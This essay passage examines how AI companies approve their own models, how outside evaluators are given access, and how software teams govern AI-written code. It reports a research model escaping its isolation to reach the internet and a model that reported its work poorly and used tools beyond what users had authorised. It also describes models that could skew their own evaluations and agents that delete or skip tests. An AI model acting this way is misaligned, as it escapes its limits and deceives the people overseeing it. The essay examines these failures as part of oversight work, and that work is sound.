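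Reading 150 changes at 12 minutes each takes 30 hours. Skimming all 1,000 changes in the same time would allow less than two minutes each. A careful reader who catches 80% of the faults in the sample would find 2.4 of the 20 faults on average, so skimming would find more if it caught more than 12% of them. Skimming may therefore block more bad changes, but the owner would not learn how many it had missed. The careful sample gives an estimate of the failure rate, which the owner needs to decide whether to continue the arrangement.

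The sample has to be random, and nobody should draw it until the agent has finished, because a developer who picks which changes to show the owner will tend to pick good ones. The owner could also have someone from the shop's accounts department check the expected amounts in every change that touches refunds, while the developers read a sample of the rest. The count should restart whenever the shop switches to a new model, because 150 clean changes from the old model are little evidence of how often the new one makes errors.

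## How do AI companies decide on releases when their own models help test them?

Releasing a model is a bigger commitment than merging a patch because it covers everything people will later ask the model to do. Nobody can read a random sample of that work before it exists, so the company has to rely on tests. By 2026, its own models were helping to build those tests, run them and grade the results. People still make the release decision at both Anthropic and OpenAI, but much of what they know about a new model comes through other models.

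### How Anthropic approved Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, ties safeguards to what a model can do. Under the rules in place when the company released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, any model that crossed certain thresholds, such as one for help with biological weapons, needed a stricter set of protections, called an AI Safety Level.

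In the model's system card, Anthropic described how it chose the level. It tested several snapshots (versions saved during training), including some without the usual safety training, and counted every snapshot's scores in its assessment. Specialist teams for biology, hacking and "takeoff" (a rapid speed-up in AI progress) tested the model and wrote a report. A separate team, Alignment Stress Testing, criticised the report. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, and the chief executive received both documents and decided which level applied.

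This procedure separates tasks that the coding agent in the refund example combined. The people who test the model don't decide whether to release it, and someone is assigned to find fault with the tests. But the testers, the critics and the decision-makers all work for the company that wants to sell the model.

The hardest judgement concerned AI research. The threshold was whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. The company had set benchmark scores below which it could easily rule this out, but Opus 4.6 had roughly reached them, so Anthropic relied mainly on impressions of how the model handled long, complex tasks and on a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought the model could do the job with current or near-future tools, although some thought it could with powerful enough software around it. In one automated test, an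 experimental set-up had more than doubled the model's performance.

Sixteen is a small sample. If one in ten comparable employees had thought the model could do the job, a random group of 16 would still have included none of them about 19% of the time. Anthropic acknowledged that confidently ruling out its thresholds was becoming harder. It responded by writing a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, to the standard its policy requires once a model has crossed the threshold. This is sensible when a measurement can no longer settle the question, because the stricter duty applies whether or not the model has crossed the threshold. However, Anthropic planned to publish the report shortly after the launch, so outsiders could not read it before the release.

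The hacking tests had also become too easy. Opus 4.6 scored about 100% on one set of problems when it had 30 attempts at each, and Anthropic wrote that its current benchmarks could no longer track progress. Decision-makers can't use a test that every new model passes to judge whether this model is more dangerous than the last one. The policy had no formal threshold for hacking anyway.

### The model that debugged its own tests

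Anthropic also disclosed that it had used Opus 4.6 extensively, through its coding agent Claude Code, to debug the software evaluating Opus 4.6, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. It acknowledged that a misaligned model, one with goals its makers did not intend, could influence the tools that measure it this way.

Suppose a test runs the model 100 times on a task that might reveal dangerous behaviour, and the behaviour appears in five runs. Some other runs crash, and an engineer asks the model to clean up the results. If the model drops ten runs as crashes, including the five dangerous ones, the report will show no dangerous behaviour in 90 runs. The model could do this without bad intentions, because a run where it behaved strangely may look a lot like a crash.

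Anthropic thought the risk was small for Opus 4.6 because it believes that models trained with its current methods are unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals of their own, and because it found no evidence of such goals in this one. The second reason is weaker evidence than it seems, since some of the testing presumably relied on tools the model had helped to repair. The argument about training methods doesn't have that weakness, and neither do tests that outsiders ran with their own tools. But both of Anthropic's reasons address only deliberate deception by the model, not unintended mistakes like the one with the crashed runs.

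Anthropic was more worried about later models. It expected that teams under pressure might accept code changes they don't fully understand, or rely on a model for tasks that affect whether an evaluation can be trusted. It was monitoring this risk and developing safeguards. One safeguard that would take little effort is to plant runs with known dangerous behaviour among the real ones and check whether the final report includes them in its count. A person would have to choose the runs and keep the list away from the model.

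### Judges from the same family

Anthropic uses Claude models for grading as well as debugging. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reviewed transcripts from Opus 4.6's training, and automated audits covered thousands more. In June 2026, critics objected that the evaluators of a later model, Claude Opus 4.8, were mostly Claude models. The experiments on model judges lend this objection some support, because judges often accept their own model's errors more readily than other models'.

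A company still has good reasons to use its own models as judges. They may be the best judges available, and the company can show them confidential transcripts without sending those to a competitor. A judge that misses some bad behaviour can be useful for comparing models, as long as it misses the same share for each model.

Let $t$ be the share of a model's transcripts that contain bad behaviour and $s$ the share of those that the judge recognises. If the judge raises no false alarms, the company measures a rate of

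$$t\,s.$$

Suppose an old model misbehaves in 4% of transcripts and the judge recognises 75% of those cases, so the measured rate is 3%. The new model misbehaves in 5% of transcripts, but more subtly, and the judge recognises only half of the cases, so the measured rate is 2.5%. The company would report an improvement even though the new model misbehaves more often. Comparisons with earlier models are among the most common claims in system cards. To support such a comparison, a company needs people to label a sample of transcripts from each model to estimate $s$ separately for each.

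The research behind the models is shifting in the same direction. Anthropic stated in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development, with people mainly reviewing and approving. The figure covers research and development, not release decisions, and it depends on what Anthropic counts as leading. But the people reviewing that work have the same job as the software reviewers who could not keep up when code output tripled. If some of that work produces tests for the next Claude model, the release decision will depend on how carefully somebody approved those tests months earlier.

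### When the review comes before internal use

Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff widely use an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, the model it announced in April 2026. It had never done this before, but training had suggested that the model would be unusually capable, and a capable model can do damage inside the company before any customer uses it. The early version passed, and staff got access on 24 February.

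In testing, the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without help. Anthropic decided against a general release and gave access only to a limited set of partners for defensive security work. It said the Responsible Scaling Policy had not required this decision.

Anthropic had just changed the policy. Under the third version, it regularly publishes Risk Reports on its models, and when it releases a significantly more capable one, it must publish a discussion of how the new model changes the analysis. The earlier policy had also committed the company to pause training if a model's abilities exceeded the company's ability to control them, but Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A duty to publish an analysis leaves more to the judgement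 of the people making later decisions than a fixed trigger does. With Mythos Preview, that judgement was stricter than the written rules, but nothing guarantees that it will be next time.

Anthropic concluded, with more qualifications than before, that catastrophic risks from Mythos Preview remained low. It rated the risk from misalignment as very low but higher than for earlier models. It also concluded that the model did not cross the threshold for automated research, defined as compressing two years of progress into one, but it was less confident of this than for any earlier model. By Rudner's argument, Anthropic needed stronger evidence because the possible harm was greater, but its evidence had become weaker.

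### Who decides at OpenAI

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of the company's own leaders recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group works from a Capabilities Report, which assesses whether the model has crossed a risk threshold, and a Safeguards Report, which covers the protections and how well they work. The group then judges how much risk remains and advises on whether the model is safe enough to deploy.

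Leadership makes the release decision and can reject a recommendation, so the recommendation is a check in the same sense as in the refund patch example. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also makes deciding whether a risk is acceptable a separate step from identifying and analysing it.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns over OpenAI's change of structure, argues that responsibility at the company reaches beyond its executives. It points out that state attorneys general obtained commitments about these safety decisions, and that such decisions are the one narrow area where the OpenAI nonprofit kept total control. On this view, the nonprofit has to answer for how the company handled the attack on Hugging Face in July.

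OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday. OpenAI wrote that people still set the priorities and "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems". The usage data offer some support for this, because high-level planning made up only a minimal part of what the agents wrote. However, monitoring training runs was among the uses that grew notably, so agents increasingly supply the information people use to decide whether to scale or pause.

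OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether its agents had succeeded at researchers' tasks. The company counted only tasks with a known outcome and left out uncertain classifications. This helps, but a model judge is hardest to check on tasks without a clear outcome. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention.

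OpenAI has used its power to pause. After the Hugging Face attack, it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. On 7 August, preliminary evidence suggested that Astra, its next major model, might have critical hacking abilities, so OpenAI restricted the model to more secure research environments and slowed its release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concluded that Astra did meet the critical threshold, the first OpenAI model to do so. Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The framework requires safeguards during development for a model at this level, whether or not the company plans to release it. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra later in September.

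In the week after 7 August, the computing power that OpenAI gave to Astra-type models in the training it analysed fell by a further 59.2%. Other models received 17.2% more, offsetting about 85% of that drop. Restricting one model therefore moved most of the work elsewhere instead of stopping it. This makes it easier for the company to be cautious, but it also means that pausing one model barely slows the rest.

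Published test results can also change after the release decision. On 22 September, after GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI (2026) corrected the model's scores on a set of medical conversations because it had set up the earlier test wrongly. It also said it had updated some of its alignment evaluations and added results for the new versions. OpenAI was right to correct the record, but the pre-launch review had missed an ordinary configuration mistake that no model had tried to hide.

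Google DeepMind also approves its own models for release. Under the 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches a listed level of dangerous ability goes into general release only after an internal governance body judges the safety argument adequate.

### The model that reported its work badly

In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the scope of what users had authorised or for how it reported its work to them, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

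OpenAI had aimed for an October launch, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, which draws on reporting by The Wall Street Journal. The model was better than earlier ones at finishing complex tasks and less prone to "laziness", or stopping short. But it could carry on without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools or services when that was unsafe, and it was less reliable at explaining what it had done. Jain described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its limits and having it push through obstacles.

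That trade-off plausibly explains why the two faults appeared alongside the improvement, since training that rewards an agent for finishing also rewards it for getting around a refusal. A developer who receives a patch from such an agent gets better work on average but a less trustworthy report about it. A small decline in the report's quality can do more harm than a small decline in coding ability to reviewers who start from that report.

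The decision shows that a company can decline to release its own model on these grounds and accept the commercial cost. OpenAI must have compared the model's reports with some record of its actions, because the reports alone would not have revealed the fault. Jain described the standard for models that reach users only as "extremely high," so outsiders can't tell how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell short or whether a slightly better model would have passed.

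A company that holds a model back from the public can still use it internally. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* reports that OpenAI did not say whether it would keep testing the model internally, and notes that the year's incidents with runaway agents came largely from internal evaluations, not from customers. Withholding a release protects customers, but the risks inside the company depend on its earlier decisions to keep training the model or to let staff and other agents use it.

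### Approving the training as well as the release

OpenAI has started to treat training as something that needs its own approval. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published on 28 September, proposes that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a type of document used in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A safety case breaks a claim into smaller claims and gives the evidence for each, so that a critic can challenge a particular step. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration because new abilities emerge at each level of scale, which makes the argument hard to complete in advance.

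In November, OpenAI went further in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It wanted stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training and accepted that this would slow its releases, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the document. The report also describes another incident, on 20 September, in which a research model in training used a flaw in a network configuration to get around its isolation and gain limited internet access. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a "control room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The switch is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so each project doesn't have to build its own.

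Like the cap on refunds, the control room works regardless of the model's self-reports. But someone still has to notice the problem and give the order, and agents do some of the monitoring.

OpenAI also uses agents to attack its models. In December, it described agents that act as hostile auditors and search for situations in which a model misbehaves, according to the Ukrainian news report *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* (РБК-Україна). This is easier to defend than using AI for grading, because a person can confirm whatever the agents find, as experts did with the errors that OSVerify found. OpenAI acknowledges that the results depend on the auditors' methods, access and resources, and don't show how often a problem occurs in real use.

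Fixed tests cover only known problems, and models can recognise them and adjust their behaviour. OpenAI argues that fixed tests, hostile auditing and observation of real use together give better evidence than any of them alone. But some of the observation of real use happens after release, when it can only inform a decision to withdraw the model.

### What a company gains by approving its own model

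Better tests would not remove the conflict of interest, because a company with perfect tests would still decide how much risk to accept. By the earlier formula, a release is worthwhile on average when the chance $p$ of a bad outcome is below $B/(B+L)$. Suppose a good release is worth 1 unit and a bad one does 99 units of harm, spread over the company and everyone else. Then the limit on $p$ is 1%. But if the company enjoys the whole benefit and bears only a tenth of the harm, its own calculation gives

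$$\frac{1}{1+9.9}\approx 9\%.$$

A model with a 5% chance of disaster would look acceptable to the company and unacceptable to the public, even if both agreed on the evidence. The numbers are invented, and a disaster might hurt a company much more than in this example, through lawsuits, regulation and lost customers. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and what the state counts as about 80 such incidents. The gap between what the company and the public would accept shrinks as companies bear more of the harm they cause, but it can't close for the largest harms, because no company could pay for them.

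OpenAI's chief scientist wants commitments such as the company's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's policy to become widely mandatory and to be enforced by outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Until then, outsiders can inspect these companies only on terms the companies accept.

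### Letting assessors in

Outside assessors of AI models sometimes run their own tests and sometimes review the company's. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes a review of the second kind for the launch of gpt-oss, models that anyone can download and modify. OpenAI trained the models further to see how dangerous a malicious user could make them. Because this took so much computing power, it asked outside assessors to review its methods and results instead of repeating the work. Such a review can reveal a badly designed test, but the reviewers still have to trust that the company ran the test as described.

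In early 2026, METR arranged a broader exercise with several companies, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each participant gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and a wide range of non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. It assessed companies rather than single models and planned to repeat the exercise periodically instead of waiting for a release, which suits a year in which the worst incidents involved unreleased models.

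In September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company. Sam Altman also promised evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI. The two companies made quite different arrangements.

Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture for embedded evaluation. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will evaluate Anthropic's models, attack them to expose faults, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes access comparable to an employee's. Embedded evaluators would observe models during training, follow decisions about building and deploying them, and speak directly to staff. They could then check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, which no test of a finished model can show. Each company expects to invest at least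 $1 billion over five years. Many details were undecided at the announcement, including how evaluators should report their findings.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a widely read newsletter, collects the published terms.

| Assessor | What it examines at OpenAI | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
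| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run; a wider study of monitoring is provisional |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and will also publish findings |

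Apollo will assess four claims in the safety case: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The claims depend on each other. If monitors can't detect the reasoning, a record of internal use without attempted subversion is much weaker evidence, because attempts may have gone unnoticed.

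### Access

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, considers OpenAI's terms for the four assessors far too narrow. Von Arx told NPR that only two of them seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

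This matters because an assessor can't request documents it doesn't know to ask for. Suppose a team dropped a test shortly before a release because it kept producing awkward results. The remaining tests would look fine, and the assessor could verify every number in them without learning about the dropped test. An employee could mention it, but is less likely to do so if the company will hear about the conversation first. The same problem arises when a developer picks which changes the owner sees, except that here the company also picks the people the assessor talks to.

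OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers who had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said it fired them over how they had shared information with outsiders, which they dispute. According to thezvi, all three see the new terms as a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access in the same week, and asking colleagues why they had to negotiate at all given what Altman had promised.

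METR also got less than it had proposed. It had asked to analyse internal incidents, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had outlined. thezvi notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. They examine models, tests and monitors, but when a company certifies its own models, much of the risk lies in what it does with the results.

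OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees OpenAI hasn't yet approved, and there is a procedure for getting formal statements about what they learn informally. OpenAI also has to protect confidential information and the security of its models, including one that can break into well-protected systems. But security doesn't explain every restriction, because an assessor with access to unreleased models and source code already has more dangerous material than most of the company's Slack messages.

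ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI also agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The programme's narrower assessments may satisfy that commitment even if they fall short of Altman's.

### Publication

Under Apollo's publication rules, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It may publish claims based on conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms them or Apollo can establish them independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a claim, Apollo may report that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions.

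These terms are better than a simple veto because readers can learn that OpenAI would not confirm a statement about its testing, which tells them there is something to ask about. But they won't learn what the statement was, and they have to take a conclusion without its evidence on trust. Public readers would then rely on Apollo's reputation much as they now rely on OpenAI's, which is still an improvement if Apollo has less to gain from a favourable answer.

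Transluce's restriction is more serious in one respect, because Transluce can examine alignment tests on unreleased models but cannot tell the public about results for models that stay internal. If OpenAI held back a model because Transluce had found that the tests missed something, the public might never learn of the finding.

### Money

Who pays also differs. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly because of the work's "importance and urgency", but thinks the money should eventually come from governments or a common pool, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. The two SEC commissioners complained about this kind of direct payment in financial auditing.

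On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". At a minimum, they wrote, AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on what they find. Nothing in the announcement suggests that Accenture's fee depends on its findings. The condition about other business is harder to meet, because Accenture helps companies and governments deploy AI, and in December 2025 it had announced a partnership with Anthropic to bring Claude to its corporate clients. Accenture could therefore lose sales as well as a client if it published a harsh report on Claude.

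METR was discussing taking part in the work at Anthropic with its own funding, and it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, is among those who still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Such ties are hard to avoid because people who understand frontier models well enough to assess them have often worked with the people who build them. Using several assessors with different ties helps if they can all examine the same material. OpenAI's four assessors have mostly separate tasks, so comparing their findings would reveal little about whether one of them had been too lenient.

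Goodfire raises a similar question about independence. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and thezvi compares the arrangement to contract work. The newsletter also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but a company whose job is to help a client debug its models is hard to treat as an outside auditor. An auditor that helps fix a client's accounts ends up auditing its own work, which is one of the SEC staff's four warning signs.

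Anthropic says that embedded evaluators "do not reduce our accountability" and only make it easier to verify. Anthropic is right to keep that responsibility, because the evaluators don't decide whether to release a model and can't compensate anyone it harms. For the same reason, Anthropic shouldn't treat a favourable report from Accenture as a certificate. If its leaders released a model because the evaluators had raised no objection, each side could later blame the other, as the two law firms in *Lacey* could.

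OpenAI and Transluce intend to start a second assessment in early 2027, lasting about eight weeks. For that assessment, OpenAI plans to show Transluce how it uses its evaluation results to decide whether to release models.

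## Where have software teams drawn the line?

An AI company makes a few major release decisions a year, while a busy software team can make hundreds a day. Many teams have now written down who may approve AI-written code. Their rules range from refusing anything an agent submits to forbidding people to review the code.

### Projects that insist on a human author

LLVM is an open-source toolkit for building compilers, the programs that turn source code into instructions a computer can run. Anyone can propose a change, and the project's maintainers review it. Contributors may use any tool, but they must read and review everything a language model wrote before asking anyone else to. They must be able to answer questions about it, and they should label work that contains a lot of AI-generated content. The contributor counts as the author and is fully accountable.

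LLVM's *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions*, the note that accompanied the project's new rules, attributes them to a growing number of AI-assisted "nuisance contributions" during 2025. Reid Kleckner, who proposed the change, closed the proposal on 16 January 2026 after months of discussion.

The rule is mainly about review time. Suppose a review takes 30 minutes and one in ten unread submissions is useful. Maintainers then spend five hours for each useful change, while each submitter may have spent a minute on a prompt. LLVM calls such submissions "extractive" because reviewing them takes more effort than they are worth to the project. A contributor who reads the code first takes on part of that work and will probably drop some of the bad changes before a maintainer sees them.

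LLVM also bans agents that act in its online spaces without human approval, including review tools that post comments nobody has read. The one exception is a bot that maintains certain build files. LLVM does accept machine evidence, and one of its examples of a good contribution includes a proof from Alive2, a tool that checks whether a compiler's optimisations preserve a program's behaviour.

LLVM also bars anyone from using AI to fix issues labelled "good first issue", because the project keeps those for newcomers to learn from. Even if an agent fixed them well, the project would lose a way of training future maintainers.

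Anyone who submits a patch to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, adds a "Signed-off-by" line certifying that they have the right to contribute the code. The kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* document forbids AI agents to add this line because only humans can legally make that certification. The person submitting the patch must review all the AI-generated code, add their own sign-off, and take full responsibility for the contribution. An assistant may find a bug, write the fix and test it, but it must never send anything itself.

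Since the signature concerns the code's legal origin, better models would not remove the need for it. The kernel's developers address reliability separately, by telling assistants to try to reproduce any bug that isn't trivial, because many unverified reports turn out to be invalid. They also tell assistants to say what they could not build or test.

Sasha Levin, a kernel developer, added the document in December 2025, after the project's maintainers had agreed on the principle. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), Levin promised to write the rules down but did not commit to enforcing them. The document sets no penalty, and a maintainer who receives a signed patch can't tell whether the signer read it. LLVM's requirement that contributors answer questions is easier to check, unless they pass the questions to a model, which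 LLVM's maintainers also discourage.

### Refusing AI contributions

Commenting on LLVM's draft in *Strengthen our quality standards and connect AI contribution policy to it*, Kant (2025) described the AI policy of QEMU, a program that imitates one kind of computer on another, as "much stricter". QEMU's policy does have a section on exceptions.

AI Contribution Policies' *Human Responsible* (2026) is a ready-made policy that any project can adopt. It bars all submissions from bots and agents. Contributors must write each issue, description and reply in their own words and be able to explain their code line by line. Maintainers may close a submission if they suspect AI use, without giving proof or an explanation. Repeated or deliberate violations lead to a ban.

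The template allows for some false rejections and includes an apology for them. That may be reasonable for a project with one overworked maintainer, since closing a suspicious submission takes seconds, but the burden of a mistake falls on an honest contributor whose work looked machine-made.

The template's rule on disclosure is harder to defend. Contributors may use whatever they like on their own computers, but a project may automatically close a submission that mentions AI. Contributors who used AI therefore do better by hiding it, and maintainers lose a sign of which submissions need closer review. It's true, as stated in the template, that disclosure doesn't make a bad contribution acceptable, but LLVM uses labels to help reviewers without treating them as an excuse.

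### Companies that add checks before a person approves

Companies can't refuse code from their own engineers, so their rules cover what happens before a change goes live. Docusign, which sells software for signing agreements, says AI helps create about three-quarters of its new code. According to IT Brew's *How Docusign is leaning in on AI (and code review and champions)*, engineers must label AI-assisted changes and prove that they tested the code before anyone reviews it. Docusign also built an AI reviewer that applies company rules, such as how code may access databases. Human reviewers remain accountable for whatever reaches customers.

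Docusign also uses mutation testing, in which engineers deliberately put small faults into the code to see whether the tests detect them. In the refund example, a tool might change the function to always return zero. If the agent's four tests still pass, they aren't properly checking what the function returns. Mutation testing is a good defence against an agent that writes tests that pass whatever the code does.

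Mutation testing would not expose the misread bug report. The agent's tests expect a refund of the list price, so they would fail almost every altered version of the code and look thorough. They would fail even a version in which the tool happened to replace "list price" with "amount paid", which is the correct refund.

IT Brew gives no defect figures, so it's unclear how well these conditions work. The photo-editing company Photoroom published an essay that objects more broadly to making people accountable for approvals. According to the essay, an engineer who can only approve finished work has responsibility without control, because rejecting it at that point feels like slowing everyone down. Docusign's process partly addresses this objection, since about 75 engineers, roughly one per team, gave feedback that shaped the rules.

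### The disputed rule at Amazon

In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in a week, including an outage of about six hours that stopped customers from checking out. The Financial Times then reported on an internal email and briefing note. According to The Decoder's account of that report, *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, the briefing linked a "trend of incidents" to AI-assisted changes, and junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's approval for such changes.

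Amazon disputes most of this. It says none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that one, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also calls the reported approval requirement false, and told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers don't need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes.

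Eva Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that the Financial Times had seen two versions of the briefing, and only the earlier one mentioned AI. She also cites a CNBC report on a note in which Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible, announced "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop.

The two accounts are partly compatible, because an engineer who acts on an AI tool's advice has made an AI-assisted change without any AI-written code. They conflict on the approval rule, unless managers planned it and then dropped it, or meant it only for the critical systems. The evidence doesn't show that Amazon ever put the rule into force, so the rule is a poor precedent.

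Even if the rule existed, it might not have prevented the one incident that both sides connect to AI. To catch the mistake, senior engineers would have had to know that the wiki was out of date, and a rule triggered by AI-written code would not have applied. Amazon says its systems let one mistake spread further than it should have. That calls for limits that work no matter who makes the mistake, such as the cap on refunds.

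Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems after an incident in its cloud business that the Financial Times linked to an AI coding tool. The company maintained that such incidents can happen with any tool.

### May the person who asked for the change approve it?

GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* tells developers that when they have Copilot's coding agent write a change, their own approval doesn't count toward the number a project requires, and another reviewer must approve it. *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks*, from GitHub's owner Microsoft, explains that this guarantees an independent review.

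GitHub in effect treats the developer who set the task as having helped produce the change. This suits the refund case, because the developer who passed on an ambiguous bug report may read the patch with the same misunderstanding. But the safeguard applies only where a project requires approvals, and someone who works alone has no second person to ask.

GitHub is less clear about whether Copilot may approve its own work. By default, Copilot's reviewer already checks the work of Copilot's coding agent. In August 2026, GitHub extended automatic reviews to changes written by bots, including that agent. In September, it let administrators count Copilot's approval toward the required number of approvals, but the announcement doesn't address changes Copilot itself wrote. Microsoft's guidance that such changes need human approval suggests a person must still sign off. A company should confirm this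 before it turns the feature on. GitHub cancels Copilot's approval if anyone changes the code afterwards, as it does with a human reviewer's.

GitHub's advice was more cautious a few months earlier. @IT's *AIが書いたコード「問題なさそう」こそ本当は危ない GitHubが警告する“地雷”の正体* (2026), a Japanese summary of GitHub's May guide to reviewing agents' changes, reports that GitHub recommended AI review as a filter before human review, not a replacement for it. GitHub also told reviewers to check whether an agent had deleted tests, skipped them or changed the settings so that failures no longer block a merge. For any fix to complex code, it advised them to ask for a test that fails without the fix and passes with it.

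GitHub's own measurements suggest that AI reviewers miss many bugs, even when several work together. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026) reports that the most thorough setting, which uses eight AI reviewers and a ninth to check their findings, caught an estimated 67% of issues at a median cost of $7.90 per review. The lightest setting caught 57% for $0.19. On a benchmark of 219 changes, models from two companies together caught 66.2% of critical bugs, compared with 61.3% for the best single-model arrangement at the same budget, so adding the second company's model reduced the number of missed critical bugs by only about an eighth.

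A team that relied only on the best of these settings would still miss about a third of the issues. The true share is probably higher, because the estimate leaves out issues that nobody found.

### Sorting changes by risk

Anthropic launched Claude Ship, a set of agents that review, repair and approve code changes, on 23 November 2026. A team using it writes a policy file that states which changes Claude may approve and which need a person. If the policy allows it and automatic merging is on, a change can go live without human intervention, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026). Anthropic warns that the product may miss bugs and security flaws.

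Whoever writes the policy makes these release decisions in advance. Anthropic recommends that most customers first run the approval agent in observe-only mode, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026). In that mode, Claude's verdicts have no effect, and a team can compare them with its reviewers' decisions. The comparison will miss any fault that both Claude and the reviewers overlook.

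The team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has other agents check the code Claude writes, according to @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*, a Japanese summary of an October 2026 post by Anthropic. Claude writes about 90% of the code, runs the tests and has another agent review the change in a fresh conversation. Several agents then look for bugs in parallel, others vote on each finding, and a separate review covers security. Any unresolved finding blocks the merge.

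A classifier then reads the change and decides how much human approval it needs.

| Risk | Examples | Human approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Documentation, wording, features only staff can see | None, if the automatic checks pass |
| Medium | Ordinary product changes, caching, the instructions given to the model | One |
| High | The riskiest code | Two |

A second classifier can require human review even when the risk level doesn't. Staff use new features before customers do, and engineers can switch off a faulty feature quickly.

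This has people review the changes where mistakes would be serious, but automated classifiers decide which changes those are. A dangerous change that both classifiers rate as harmless gets no human approval, and if both are Claude models, they may well misjudge the same changes. One protection is a fixed list of files that need human approval regardless of how the classifiers rate the change. Anthropic does route some code to people automatically.

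Between June and September, the team's merged changes more than doubled, and the share it had to reverse fell by more than 40%. Twice as many changes with a 40% lower reversal rate would still mean a fifth more reversals in total. The lower rate is encouraging, but the figures come from the company that sells the product, and the team may have been merging a safer mix of changes. As at the company where code output tripled, the rate also leaves out faults that nobody noticed.

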